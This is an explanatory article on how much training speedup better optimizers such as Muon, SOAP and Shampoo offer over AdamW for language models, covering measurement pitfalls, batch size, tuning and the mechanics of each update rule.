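# How much training speedup remains in better optimizers, and what it implies for automated AI research

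## What a training speedup is and how it is measured

An optimizer is the rule that turns a neural network's measured errors into changes to its weights, the numbers that determine what the network does. Training a large language model means applying that rule tens of thousands of times or more, so a better rule can bring a model to the same quality with less text, computation or time. AdamW, a refinement of an older optimizer, Adam, has long been the standard choice for language models. Newer optimizers, of which Muon is the best known, have begun to replace it in some large training runs.

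The headroom is the speedup still available beyond the best optimizers now in use, and its size is an open question. It matters for cost because most of the cost of training a model can come from the main phase of training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that this phase accounted for over 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model. Headroom also matters because AI systems may come to do optimizer research themselves. The work suits them because the code is short, each experiment returns a single number, and a gain can carry over to later training runs. If AI systems can improve the training of their successors, the headroom limits how much of that improvement can come from better optimizers.

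Published estimates of the speedup from better optimizers differ widely. For Muon alone, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2 times the speed of AdamW. Estimates can differ this much because researchers define "speedup" differently, or because some tuned AdamW more carefully than others before comparing against it.

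### The parts of a training run

A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It has anywhere from millions to more than a trillion weights, also called parameters. During pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. The loss is the average of −log(p) over these predictions, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a loss of 3.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 4%. A lower loss means better predictions, and careful comparisons measure it on text the model has not trained on.

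The gradient lists, for every parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Computing it over the whole body of text before each change would be hopelessly slow. Training therefore estimates it from a random sample, the batch, by averaging the gradients of the examples in it. One such estimate followed by one change to the weights is a step. In general form, a step is

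θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η·uₜ − η·λ·θₜ

Here θ stands for the parameters and uₜ for the direction that the optimizer computes from the current and past gradients. Optimizers differ in how they compute uₜ. The learning rate η sets how far the parameters move, and the weight decay λ pulls each one slightly towards zero. Researchers choose η, λ, the batch size and a few other settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts.

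Two relations connect the quantities that a speedup can refer to. The number of tokens, D, equals the batch size in tokens times the number of steps. Compute, the number of arithmetic operations, is roughly C = 6ND for a model with N parameters. For each parameter and token, making the prediction takes about two operations and computing the gradient takes about four more. Training a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 24 billion tokens thus needs about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. With batches of half a million tokens, it takes 48,000 steps.

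The 24 billion tokens amount to 20 per parameter, a ratio that comes from DeepMind's work on Chinchilla. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found, from training more than 400 models, that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion as the compute budget grows. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. A run's Chinchilla ratio is its tokens per parameter divided by 20, so "8× Chinchilla" means 160 tokens per parameter.

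The Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given training budget and ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. Developers often train small models for much longer because they are cheaper to run. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's LLaMA-3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, about 95 times the Chinchilla ratio. The best ratio also depends on the data and the optimizer. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024), a replication attempt, cites evidence that better data lowers it. On one web corpus, Qiu and colleagues put it at 9.6 tokens per parameter for Adam and 7.4 for Muon.

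### Four ways to count

An optimizer's speedup over AdamW is the amount of training AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needs to reach the same loss with the same model. The amount of training can be measured in steps, tokens, compute or wall-clock time.

Two runs almost never end on exactly the same loss, so researchers have to estimate the ratio. For each model size, Wen and colleagues fit a curve to AdamW's results, L(D) = αD^(−B) + β, and solve for the number of tokens AdamW would have needed to reach the rival's loss. Qiu and colleagues do much the same with compute and call the result a compute multiplier. When the rival's loss is lower than any AdamW reached, they extend AdamW's curve beyond its last point, which makes those values less certain. Their count of operations leaves out the optimizer's own arithmetic, so for a model of fixed size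 the compute multiplier is very nearly a token ratio.

The same speedup can be expressed as different percentages, depending on which optimizer's budget is the baseline. At 1.4×, AdamW needs a 40% larger budget than the rival optimizer, which means that switching from AdamW to the rival saves 29%. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) divides by the rival's budget, so it describes a multiplier of 1.4 as a 40% saving.

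The speedup in training time can differ from the speedup in tokens because a more elaborate optimizer takes longer per step. Suppose AdamW needs 140,000 steps of one second each, and another optimizer with the same batch size needs 100,000 steps of 1.1 seconds. The second optimizer's speedup is 1.4× in both steps and tokens. Its training time is 30.6 hours instead of 38.9, a speedup of 1.4 / 1.1 = 1.27×. If its steps took 20% longer than AdamW's, the speedup in time would be 1.17×, and if they took 40% longer, there would be no speedup.

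The extra time depends heavily on the set-up. Muon does its additional matrix work once per step regardless of batch size, so this work takes up a smaller share of each step's time when batches are bigger. Wen and colleagues cite work in which a good implementation keeps the extra computation of such optimizers under 10% per step. *Turbo-Muon* (2025) gives 10–20% as typical for Muon where memory limits the batch on each chip.

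In extreme cases, an optimizer that learns more per token can still be slower in wall-clock time. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, trained language models of 18 and 34 million parameters on a single GPU, with only 4,096 tokens per step and Muon's unoptimized reference code. Muon reached a lower loss from the same data every time. But the optimizer took up more than half of Muon's training time, compared with about 9% for AdamW, and at equal time AdamW had the lower average loss over the run. Muon processed 38% and 47% as many tokens per second as AdamW on the two models, so it would have needed a token speedup of between 2.1× and 2.7× to break even. The experimental conditions were far from those of a large training run, and Akhtar and colleagues warn against extrapolating from them.

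A speedup measured in steps can differ from one measured in tokens, even when the optimizer stays the same. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) retrained a one-billion-parameter model while enlarging the batch in stages. The run took 43% fewer steps and ended at a slightly better loss. That is a 1.75× speedup in steps but roughly none in tokens or compute, because each step processed more text.

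### Critical batch size

Increasing the batch size reduces the number of training steps only up to a point. A gradient from a small batch is mostly noise, and doubling the batch gives a much better estimate, so the model needs about half as many steps. Once the batch is very large, any two random batches yield almost the same gradient, and doubling it again barely reduces the number of steps. The critical batch size marks the transition between these two regimes.

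McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, gave the trade-off a formula. If S is the number of steps and E the number of training examples needed to reach a given loss, and S_min and E_min are the smallest possible values of each, then

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is B_crit = E_min / S_min, where E_min is the minimum amount of data and S_min is the minimum number of steps. Because E is the batch size B times S, the formula relating S and E gives S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B) and E = E_min(1 + B/B_crit). A run at the critical size therefore takes twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum data. At four times the critical size, it takes 1.25 times the minimum steps but five times the minimum data.

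The table applies these formulas and the earlier example to three changes in a training run. Values above 1 are savings and values below 1 are losses. Compute includes only the model's own operations. The last two rows assume that extra chips keep step time constant.

| Change | Steps | Tokens | Compute | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better optimizer, same batch, 10% longer steps | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.27× |
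| Same optimizer, twice the batch on twice the chips, far below the critical size | about 2× | about 1× | about 1× | about 2× |
| Same optimizer, from the critical size to four times that size, on four times the chips | 1.6× | 0.4× | 0.4× | 1.6× |

In the last row, the run finishes sooner but uses two and a half times as much compute. A developer with spare chips and a deadline might accept that, but one whose chips are all busy gains nothing, because the run takes capacity away from other work. Training for fewer steps with a huge batch can therefore save calendar time without saving compute.

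Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, define the critical batch size as the largest batch at which the step count stays within 20% of perfect scaling. By that measure, it grows with the amount of training data and hardly at all with model size. Merrill and colleagues found that it also changes within a run, starting near zero, rising quickly and levelling off at around 17 million tokens. As an example of current batch sizes, NVIDIA's pretraining experiments in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) use batches that grow to 50 and 75 million tokens.

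The formula is a rough guide. It implies that the smallest possible batch always makes the best use of data, but with AdamW the best batch size grows with the number of tokens (Schaipp, 2026, *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*).

Optimizers also differ in their critical batch sizes, so the speedup of one over another depends on the batch size used in the comparison. For this reason, *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) argues that comparing optimizers on a fixed number of chips is not enough, and plots the time to a target loss against the number of chips. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) counts steps at batch sizes deliberately made so large that increasing them further barely helps. This isolates the number of steps that must run one after another, but does not measure a saving in compute.

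### Why small differences in loss matter

Loss falls slowly as compute rises. Over a wide range the relation is close to a power law,

L ∝ C^(−α)

and Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), put α at about 0.054. For small changes this gives ΔC/C ≈ −(1/α) × ΔL/L. With α = 0.05 the multiplier is 20, so a 2% change in loss corresponds to about a 40% change in compute, as Qiu and colleagues note. Compounding makes it a little worse: an optimizer that ends 2% too high needs 1.02²⁰, or about 1.49 times, the compute to catch up.

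Text is partly unpredictable, so some loss remains however large the model is. The simple power law omits this irreducible loss. Fits that include it have the form L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where E now stands for the irreducible loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows, for the Pythia family of models, that omitting this term can change the fitted exponent nearly twofold.

The rule of thumb holds at the model sizes used in most optimizer studies. Schaipp quotes a corrected version of the Chinchilla fit with a loss floor of 1.82 and exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. For 1.2 billion parameters and 24 billion tokens, that formula gives a local slope of about 0.048, almost the same as the simple law. At Chinchilla's own size, the slope falls to about 0.014 because most of the remaining loss is the floor, and 1% of loss corresponds to roughly 70% of compute. Estimating a speedup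 therefore requires more precise loss measurements for larger models.

### Tuning and the end of the run

Suppose two optimizers are equally good, but a researcher picks a poor learning rate for AdamW and its loss ends at 3.26 instead of 3.20. By the arithmetic above, the other optimizer appears almost 1.5 times as fast, entirely because of the tuning error. Using the same settings for both doesn't make the comparison fair either, because their updates differ in size and character, and the best learning rate and weight decay for one may suit the other badly. Each optimizer needs its own search, with comparable effort. As an example of the precision involved, Wen and colleagues adopt a new setting in their first round of tuning only if it lowers the loss by more than 0.003, which at a loss of 3.3 is equivalent to about 2% of compute.

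Such searches soon take too much compute as models grow. The largest model in Essential AI's tuning study, with 3.7 billion parameters, took 100 hours to train on 128 chips. Trying every combination of eight learning rates and eight weight decays at that size would take nearly 820,000 chip-hours. Researchers therefore tune small models and use a scaling rule to choose the settings for large ones. If the rule suits one optimizer better than the other, the resulting error is indistinguishable from a real change in speedup with model size.

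The learning rate schedule can also make mid-run comparisons between optimizers misleading. Most runs raise the learning rate briefly at the start and then lower it towards zero. While the rate is high, the weights change quickly, but noise in the gradient keeps the loss higher than it would otherwise be. A mid-run loss therefore reflects both real progress and the effect of this noise, which fades as the rate falls. The size of the resulting drop in loss differs between optimizers, so one that is behind at the halfway point may finish ahead.

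The same effect distorts a common shortcut, which is to plot both loss curves on one chart and note how much earlier the other optimizer reaches AdamW's final loss. If both runs follow schedules of the same length, the other optimizer's learning rate is still high when it reaches that loss, so the chart can understate its lead. If its schedule is shorter, its learning rate falls before AdamW's does, and a mid-run comparison overstates its lead. A fair test gives each optimizer a complete schedule for each budget and compares only the final losses, which requires many more runs. Zhang and colleagues avoid some of these extra runs by keeping the learning rate constant and evaluating a running average of the weights, which smooths out much of the noise without fixing the length of the run in advance.

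## How SGD, Adam, Shampoo, SOAP and Muon update a model's weights

A model with only two weights, x and y, is enough to show what a good direction uₜ in the step formula has to achieve. Suppose its loss is

½(100x² + y²)

The loss is lowest at x = y = 0. The gradient is (100x, y), and the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is 100 along x and 1 along y, so the loss surface is a long valley with steep sides and an almost flat floor.

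Plain gradient descent sets uₜ equal to the gradient, so each step multiplies x by (1 − 100η) and y by (1 − η). The steep direction, x, limits the learning rate. At η = 0.021, each step multiplies x by −1.1 and training diverges. At η = 0.01, x reaches zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 1% per step and needs 459 steps to fall from 1 to 0.01. The best constant learning rate, about 0.0198, still takes 231 steps to bring both weights down to 0.01. The online notes *Matrix Optimizers* point out that in whole networks, too, the most sensitive parameter typically limits the learning rate for all of them.

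Newton's method removes the problem by dividing by the curvature:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − H⁻¹gₜ

Here g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In the valley, H⁻¹g = (100x/100, y/1) = (x, y), so a single step from any starting point lands at the bottom. A matrix or scaling that multiplies the gradient before the step, as H⁻¹ does, is called a preconditioner.

The loss of a real network is not a perfect quadratic, so Newton's method would need many steps. Where the surface curves downwards, dividing by the negative curvature moves the weights uphill, so some methods replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation of H that has no negative curvature. The bigger obstacle is the size of H, which has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 1.2 billion weights, H has 1.4 × 10¹⁸ entries, which would take up almost six million terabytes at four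 bytes each. Even the part of H for a single layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights would fill about 1,100 terabytes, and the computation needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width.

Most practical optimizers therefore use the gradients themselves as a stand-in for curvature. At x = y = 1, the valley's gradient is (100, 1), which is larger in the direction with higher curvature. If the weights stray about equally far from the bottom in every direction, the typical size of the gradient in each direction is proportional to the curvature there, so dividing by that size has roughly the same effect as dividing by the curvature. Optimizers average over many steps because a single gradient can be misleading. At x = 0.01 and y = 1, for example, both entries equal 1 even though the curvatures differ by a factor of 100.

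The full version of this idea multiplies the gradient by E[ggᵀ]^(−1/2), where E[ggᵀ] is the matrix of average products of every pair of gradient entries. This is called whitening, and it makes the gradient's typical size the same in all directions. But E[ggᵀ] is as large as H. *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* describes Adam and Shampoo as two practical approximations of the whitening matrix, and *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (2025) describes SOAP the same way.

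### SGD with momentum

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient of a random batch, usually with momentum, a decaying sum of past gradients:

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + gₜ
uₜ = mₜ

With β = 0.9, a gradient that keeps the same sign builds up to ten times its original size, while gradients that flip from step to step largely cancel. In the valley, this speeds up movement along the floor and damps the bouncing between the walls. With the best settings, momentum cuts the number of steps from 231 to 45. It requires storing one extra number per weight. All weights still share one learning rate. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of optimizers, calls this a significant limitation for language models, whose parts can have gradients of very different sizes.

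### Adam and AdamW

Adam gives each weight its own scale. It keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the root of the second:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ
vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²
uₜ = m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

All operations apply to each weight separately. Both averages start at zero and are too small in the early steps, so Adam divides them by (1 − β₁ᵗ) and (1 − β₂ᵗ) to get m̂ and v̂. The constant ε prevents division by zero. When a weight's gradient is steady, the ratio m̂/√v̂ is close to 1 or −1, whatever the gradient's size. When the gradient is mostly noise, positive and negative values largely cancel in m̂, so the weight barely moves. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) considers the case with no averaging (β₁ = β₂ = 0), where uₜ is the sign of the gradient.

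AdamW differs from Adam only in its weight decay. The older practice was to add a decay term to the gradient, but Adam then divides that term by √v̂ too, so weights with large gradients decay less than intended. AdamW keeps the decay term η·λ·θₜ outside uₜ, so every weight decays at the same rate.

Adam works poorly when the valley lies at an angle to the x and y axes. If we rotate the valley by 45 degrees, so that the steep direction is the one in which x and y rise together, the curvature along each axis is 50.5. Giving each weight its own scale then changes both by the same factor, so training is as slow as with plain gradient descent. An optimizer that handles each weight separately doesn't use the off-diagonal entry of H, 49.5, which records how x and y interact.

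### Shampoo

Most of a language model's weights sit in layers that multiply their input by a matrix. Gupta, Koren and Singer (2018), in *Shampoo*, used this structure to capture interactions between weights at a bearable cost. For a layer with m × n weights, the gradient G is also an m × n matrix, and Shampoo accumulates two smaller square matrices from it:

L ← L + GGᵀ (m × m)
R ← R + GᵀG (n × n)
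uₜ = L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

(L here is a matrix, not the loss.) An entry of GGᵀ is large when two rows of the gradient tend to move together, and an entry of GᵀG is large when two columns do. Shampoo takes the inverse fourth root of such a matrix by finding its eigenvectors, the perpendicular directions along which the matrix only stretches, and raising each stretch factor, or eigenvalue, to the power −1/4. This shrinks the update along directions where gradients are persistently large and enlarges it along directions where they are small.

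L and R both grow with the square of the gradient, so each inverse fourth root divides the update by the square root of the gradient's size. Together the two roots cancel that size, as Adam's division does. Gupta and colleagues showed that multiplying from both sides is equivalent to applying a single mn × mn preconditioner to the flattened gradient, but that matrix never has to be formed. For the layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, L and R together take 134 megabytes, while the full matrix would take 1,100 terabytes.

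Later users of Shampoo replaced the sums with running averages, so that old gradients fade. Qiu and colleagues cite work in which exponents of 1/2 did better than the original 1/4. They also describe grafting, which keeps the direction of Shampoo's update but takes its overall size from another optimizer, such as Adam. Computing the inverse roots is slow, so implementations usually do it only about every ten steps. In between, Shampoo scales new gradients with old statistics.

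### SOAP

SOAP came from an attempt to explain Shampoo. *SOAP* (Vyas, Morwani et al., 2024) proved that an idealised Shampoo with exponents of 1/2 is the same algorithm as Adafactor run in rotated coordinates, whose axes are the eigenvectors of L and R. Adafactor is a version of Adam that saves memory by storing only the row and column totals of the squared gradients and estimating each entry from them. In the rotated coordinates, the total for row i is the eigenvalue λᵢ of L and the total for column j is the eigenvalue μⱼ of R, so both algorithms divide entry (i, j) of the rotated gradient by √(λᵢμⱼ/Σλ).

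If Shampoo is a compressed Adam in better coordinates, the obvious next step is to run the full Adam there. With Q_L and Q_R holding the eigenvectors of L and R, each step of SOAP works as follows:

1. Rotate the gradient and the momentum: G′ = Q_Lᵀ G Q_R and M′ = Q_Lᵀ M Q_R.
2. Update Adam's average of the squared entries of G′, and divide M′ by its square root to get N.
3. Rotate back: uₜ = Q_L N Q_Rᵀ.
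4. Update L and R, and every few steps refresh Q_L and Q_R.

In the turned valley, the eigenvectors run along the floor and across it. Rotating into them lines the valley up with the axes, so Adam's separate scales work again. Without either rotation, SOAP is exactly Adam. Vyas and colleagues drop the rotation on the longest side of the first and last layers, because the rotation matrix would need a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, which would make it too big.

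Infrequent refreshes hurt SOAP less than Shampoo because SOAP still adjusts its scales at every step, although its rotation becomes outdated between refreshes. SOAP has one more hyperparameter than AdamW, the number of steps between refreshes.

Vyas and colleagues note that a team scaling up Shampoo described essentially the same algorithm as SOAP in the appendix of a 2020 paper, but reported no improvement over Shampoo in unpublished experiments. Vyas and colleagues suspect that implementation details made the difference.

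### Muon

Keller Jordan and collaborators released Muon in 2024. It keeps no statistics beyond the momentum:

Mₜ = μMₜ₋₁ + Gₜ
uₜ ≈ UVᵀ, where Mₜ = UΣVᵀ

The factors U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of terms. Each term links one input direction (a column of V) to one output direction (a column of U), and its strength is a singular value (a diagonal entry of Σ). Muon keeps all the directions but sets every strength to 1, so a few strong terms cannot dominate the update.

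Computing the decomposition at every step would be too slow. Muon approximates UVᵀ with Newton-Schulz iterations, which need only matrix multiplications. It first divides M by its overall size, so that all singular values lie between 0 and 1, and then repeats

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

Substituting X = UΣVᵀ shows why this works. Because UᵀU and VᵀV are identity matrices, the result simplifies to U(aΣ + bΣ³ + cΣ⁵)Vᵀ. The singular vectors stay the same, while each singular value σ becomes aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵. Muon usually runs five iterations with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Over those iterations, a singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71.

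The coefficients are chosen for speed over accuracy, with a large a that raises small singular values quickly but leaves them scattered around 1. Even so, a singular value of 0.0005 reaches only about 0.24 after five iterations. Kim and Oh, in *Convergence of Muon with Newton-Schulz*, proved that Muon with a few iterations converges at the same rate as with the exact UVᵀ, up to a constant factor that approaches 1 very rapidly as iterations are added. Their theorem covers how fast training settles at a point where the gradient is zero, but it doesn't cover the quality of the resulting model.

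Muon is closely related to Shampoo. Bernstein and Newhouse switched off Shampoo's accumulation, so that L = GGᵀ and R = GᵀG for the current gradient alone. With G = UΣVᵀ, these become L = UΣ²Uᵀ and R = VΣ²Vᵀ, and the update is

L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4) = (UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ)(UΣVᵀ)(VΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ) = UVᵀ

This is Muon's update, applied to the gradient instead of the momentum. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* derives the same result for SOAP. Without averaging, the rotation turns G into Σ, Adam replaces each positive entry with 1, and rotating back gives UVᵀ. The three optimizers therefore differ mainly in what they store from earlier steps. Shampoo and SOAP accumulate row and column statistics, while Muon stores only the momentum.

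Researchers disagree about why these updates help. The traditional account is that Shampoo approximates curvature. Vyas and colleagues cite a proof that Shampoo with exponents of 1/2 comes close to the best preconditioner obtainable from one left and one right matrix. Bernstein and Newhouse argue that curvature need not come into it. Without averaging, they show, each optimizer picks the update Δ that minimises

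g·Δ + (s/2)‖Δ‖²

where s sets how heavily large updates count against themselves, and the optimizers differ only in how they measure the size ‖Δ‖. Ordinary length gives gradient descent and the largest single entry gives sign descent, Adam's relative. The largest singular value gives UVᵀ. That last measure limits how far an update can shift a layer's output for an input of a given length, so on this account Muon makes as much progress as it can without upsetting any layer too much. Both accounts lead to the same formula once averaging is off, so the formula cannot settle the matter. The difference must lie in what averaging contributes, and Bernstein and Newhouse leave its precise role open.

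### One gradient, three updates

A small example makes the contrast concrete. Suppose a layer has four weights and its first gradient, written row by row, is

G = [[3, 2], [2, 3]]

The gradient G is the sum of two patterns, 2.5 × [[1, 1], [1, 1]] and 0.5 × [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]. In the stronger pattern, which has singular value 5, all four weights move in the same direction. In the weaker one, which has singular value 1, the diagonal weights move in the opposite direction from the other two. At the first step, Adam's corrected averages are m̂ = G and v̂ = G², so AdamW divides each entry by its absolute value. Muon sets both singular values to 1, which gives ½[[1, 1], [1, 1]] + ½[[1, −1], [−1, 1]], the identity matrix. The table leaves out weight decay and assumes that Muon computes UVᵀ exactly.

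| Optimizer | Direction uₜ | Strength of the "together" pattern | Strength of the "against" pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | [[3, 2], [2, 3]] | 5 | 1 |
| AdamW | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 1 | 1 |

With a learning rate of 0.01, AdamW lowers all four weights by 0.01, which removes the weaker pattern from the update. Muon lowers only the two diagonal weights, so both patterns contribute equally to its update. This example was chosen to show a large difference. When each pattern involves a single weight, as in G = [[5, 0], [0, 1]], AdamW and Muon make the same update. Adam's averages also reduce the effect over later steps.

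The updates also differ in size. In a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, a typical entry of UVᵀ is 1/64 (about 0.016), while a typical entry of AdamW's update is around 0.2. Many implementations therefore multiply Muon's update by a factor that depends on the layer's shape, so that a learning rate chosen for AdamW gives steps of a similar size with Muon.

A run "with Muon" also uses AdamW for some of the weights. Muon updates the matrices inside the network, while AdamW usually updates the first layer (which turns tokens into vectors), the last layer (which turns vectors into predictions), and all weights that do not form a matrix.

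### Related optimizers

Lion is unusual because a computer search found it. In 2023, researchers at Google ran an evolutionary search over short programs. The search started from AdamW, mutated the code again and again, and kept the variants that trained small models best. The researchers then removed the parts that made little difference. What remained was

uₜ = sign(β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ)

where m is a running average of the gradient. Lion stores half as much as AdamW. Its ingredients were familiar, since Bernstein and Newhouse trace sign-based updates back to RPROP, an optimizer from 1993. *Muon is a Nuclear Lion King* places Lion and Muon in a single mathematical family, with Lion setting the entries of the momentum to ±1 and Muon setting its singular values to 1.

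Sophia is closer to Newton's method. It estimates the diagonal of H from Hessian-vector products, which give H times a chosen vector without forming H, and divides the momentum by that estimate. Like Adam, it can't account for the rotation of the turned valley, because it keeps only the diagonal. Kron is a preconditioned SGD method. Like Shampoo, it multiplies the gradient by matrices on both sides, but it learns these matrices through small corrections during training, which avoids computing inverse roots.

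Several other optimizers keep Adam's scales and try to reduce the noise in its updates. NAdamW gives the newest gradient extra weight by using β₁mₜ + (1 − β₁)gₜ in place of mₜ. MARS adds a correction based on the change between successive gradients, and Cautious AdamW skips any weight whose update points against its current gradient. The table broadly follows Wen and colleagues' grouping. Its last column shows how many numbers a straightforward implementation of each optimizer stores per weight in a square layer.

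| Family | Optimizers | What the update does | Stored numbers per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | SGD | Follows the decaying sum of gradients | 1 |
| A scale for each weight | Adam, AdamW | Divides by the typical gradient size | 2 |
| Variance-reduced Adam | NAdamW, MARS, Cautious AdamW | Adam with less noise in the numerator | 2 (MARS: 3) |
| Sign-based | Lion | Takes the sign of the momentum | 1 |
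| Diagonal curvature | Sophia | Divides by an estimate of H's diagonal | 2 |
| Matrix-based, with stored statistics | Shampoo, Kron, SOAP | Rescales whole rows and columns, or rotates and then rescales | about 3 (SOAP: 6) |
| Matrix-based, momentum only | Muon | Sets all singular values to about 1 | 1 |

### Memory, computation and splitting across chips

AdamW stores two averages for each weight. At four bytes per number, that is 8 bytes per weight, or 9.6 gigabytes for a model with 1.2 billion weights. By Ranganath's count, a typical training run uses 16 bytes per weight for weights, gradients and optimizer together, so AdamW's averages take up half. Muon uses half as much memory as AdamW for the layers it handles. SOAP uses about three times as much as AdamW, because it stores L, R and both sets of eigenvectors in addition to Adam's two averages.

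The optimizers rank differently by computation. SGD, Adam and Lion do a handful of operations per weight, which is negligible. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a post that presents a faster version of Muon's iterative procedure, counts about 30n³ operations for Muon's five iterations on an n × n layer. By the formula C = 6ND, training the same layer on a batch of B tokens takes about 6n²B operations, so Muon increases computation by a fraction of 30n³/(6n²B) = 5n/B. For n = 4,096, that is 3.9% with a batch of half a million tokens and 0.04% with 50 million. Muon's share of training time can be considerably higher, at 2% to 17% depending on the set-up, according to *Gram Newton-Schulz*.

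SOAP's matrix products take about 16n³ operations per step, fewer than Muon's. But SOAP must also refresh its eigenvectors, usually by QR decomposition, which runs much less efficiently on GPUs than matrix multiplication. Shampoo's inverse roots are similarly inefficient to compute.

These counts assume that the chips share the optimizer's work. If a hundred chips each repeat the whole calculation, the total is a hundred times as large. AdamW's work is easy to share because it treats every weight separately. Engineers can cut the list of weights anywhere and give each chip an equal slice, along with the matching averages, without changing the update.

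Matrix-based optimizers do not allow this, because the right update for one weight depends on the rest of its matrix. If the two rows of the earlier gradient [[3, 2], [2, 3]] are on different chips, the chip with only (3, 2) can at best scale it to length 1, which gives (0.83, 0.55). The other chip gets (0.55, 0.83). Muon's update for the whole matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).

To get the correct update, the chips must exchange data. Each chip can collect the full matrix and repeat the calculation, or the chips can split every multiplication and exchange intermediate results. Each chip can also process whole layers, but the load is then harder to balance because layers differ in size. Engineers can instead let each chip work only on its own block and accept an update that differs somewhat from the one a single chip would compute.

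## Contests across many tasks: tuned SGD and Adam against newer optimizers

By the early 2020s, researchers had proposed more than a hundred optimizers for neural networks. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) pointed out that most of them had been tested only in the papers that introduced them. When other researchers tuned the older optimizers properly, the newer ones' reported advantage often disappeared. These early tests are dated, since they came before Muon and SOAP, but they explain why later contests have such strict rules.

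### Early re-tests

Researchers designed LARS (2017) and LAMB (2019) for training with very large batches. Both rescale each layer's update separately, LARS on top of SGD with momentum and LAMB on top of Adam. LARS became the standard choice for a well-known speed contest in image classification, and the LAMB paper reported that Adam performed worse than LAMB at batch sizes above 16,384.

In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) repeated both comparisons after tuning the older optimizers thoroughly. They compared LARS with Nesterov momentum, a variant of SGD with momentum that gives the newest gradient extra weight. They used each optimizer to train ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, for 2,512 steps with batches of 32,768 images. Over 50 runs, both optimizers had a median accuracy of 75.97%.

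When LARS and Nesterov momentum used the same learning rate schedule, the winner depended on how the rate rose at the start of training. LARS led by 75.97% to 75.79% when the rate rose linearly, and Nesterov momentum led by 75.92% to 75.69% when it rose with the square of the step number.

Nado and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model that learns to fill in missing words, to compare against LAMB. The table shows BERT's F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, on a question-answering test after further training. The LAMB figures come from the original LAMB paper.

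| Batch size | Steps | LAMB | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 15,625 | 91.48 | 91.58 |
| 65,536, then 32,768 | 8,599 | 90.58 | 91.04 |
| 65,536 | 7,818 | no result | 90.46 |

The first difference is too small to matter much, but Adam clearly kept up. Nado and colleagues suspect that two faults, as well as weaker tuning, had held back the earlier Adam baseline. Its code left out the correction for averages that start at zero, and its learning rate jumped abruptly after the warm-up. The faulty schedule was part of the official BERT release and had spread to more than 3,000 copies of the code.

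Schmidt and colleagues studied unequal tuning more systematically. In 53,760 runs, they tested 15 optimizers on eight problems, with four learning rate schedules and four tuning budgets ranging from a single run at default settings to 75 trial runs. At default settings, Adam and several related optimizers often did well, while SGD did badly with or without momentum. Comparisons at default settings therefore favour Adam, and untuned SGD is a weak baseline for a tuned new optimizer. On one problem, for example, a tuned variant of Adam called AMSBound beat untuned SGD by 2.4% in test accuracy.

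No optimizer did best on every problem when all were tuned. Nesterov momentum often beat Adam on image classification, while RMSProp, a predecessor of Adam, did best at predicting the next character in *War and Peace*. Trying several optimizers with default settings and keeping the best worked about as well as tuning one of them. But the networks were small, and none was a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

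### Why SGD falls behind on transformers

The choice between SGD and Adam matters a lot for transformers. Zhao, Morwani and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models*, trained language models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They searched for the best learning rate for each optimizer and then varied the other settings one at a time. SGD ended at a clearly higher loss and was more sensitive to its settings. Adam, Lion, Adafactor with momentum, and Signum, which takes the sign of the momentum, performed about equally well.

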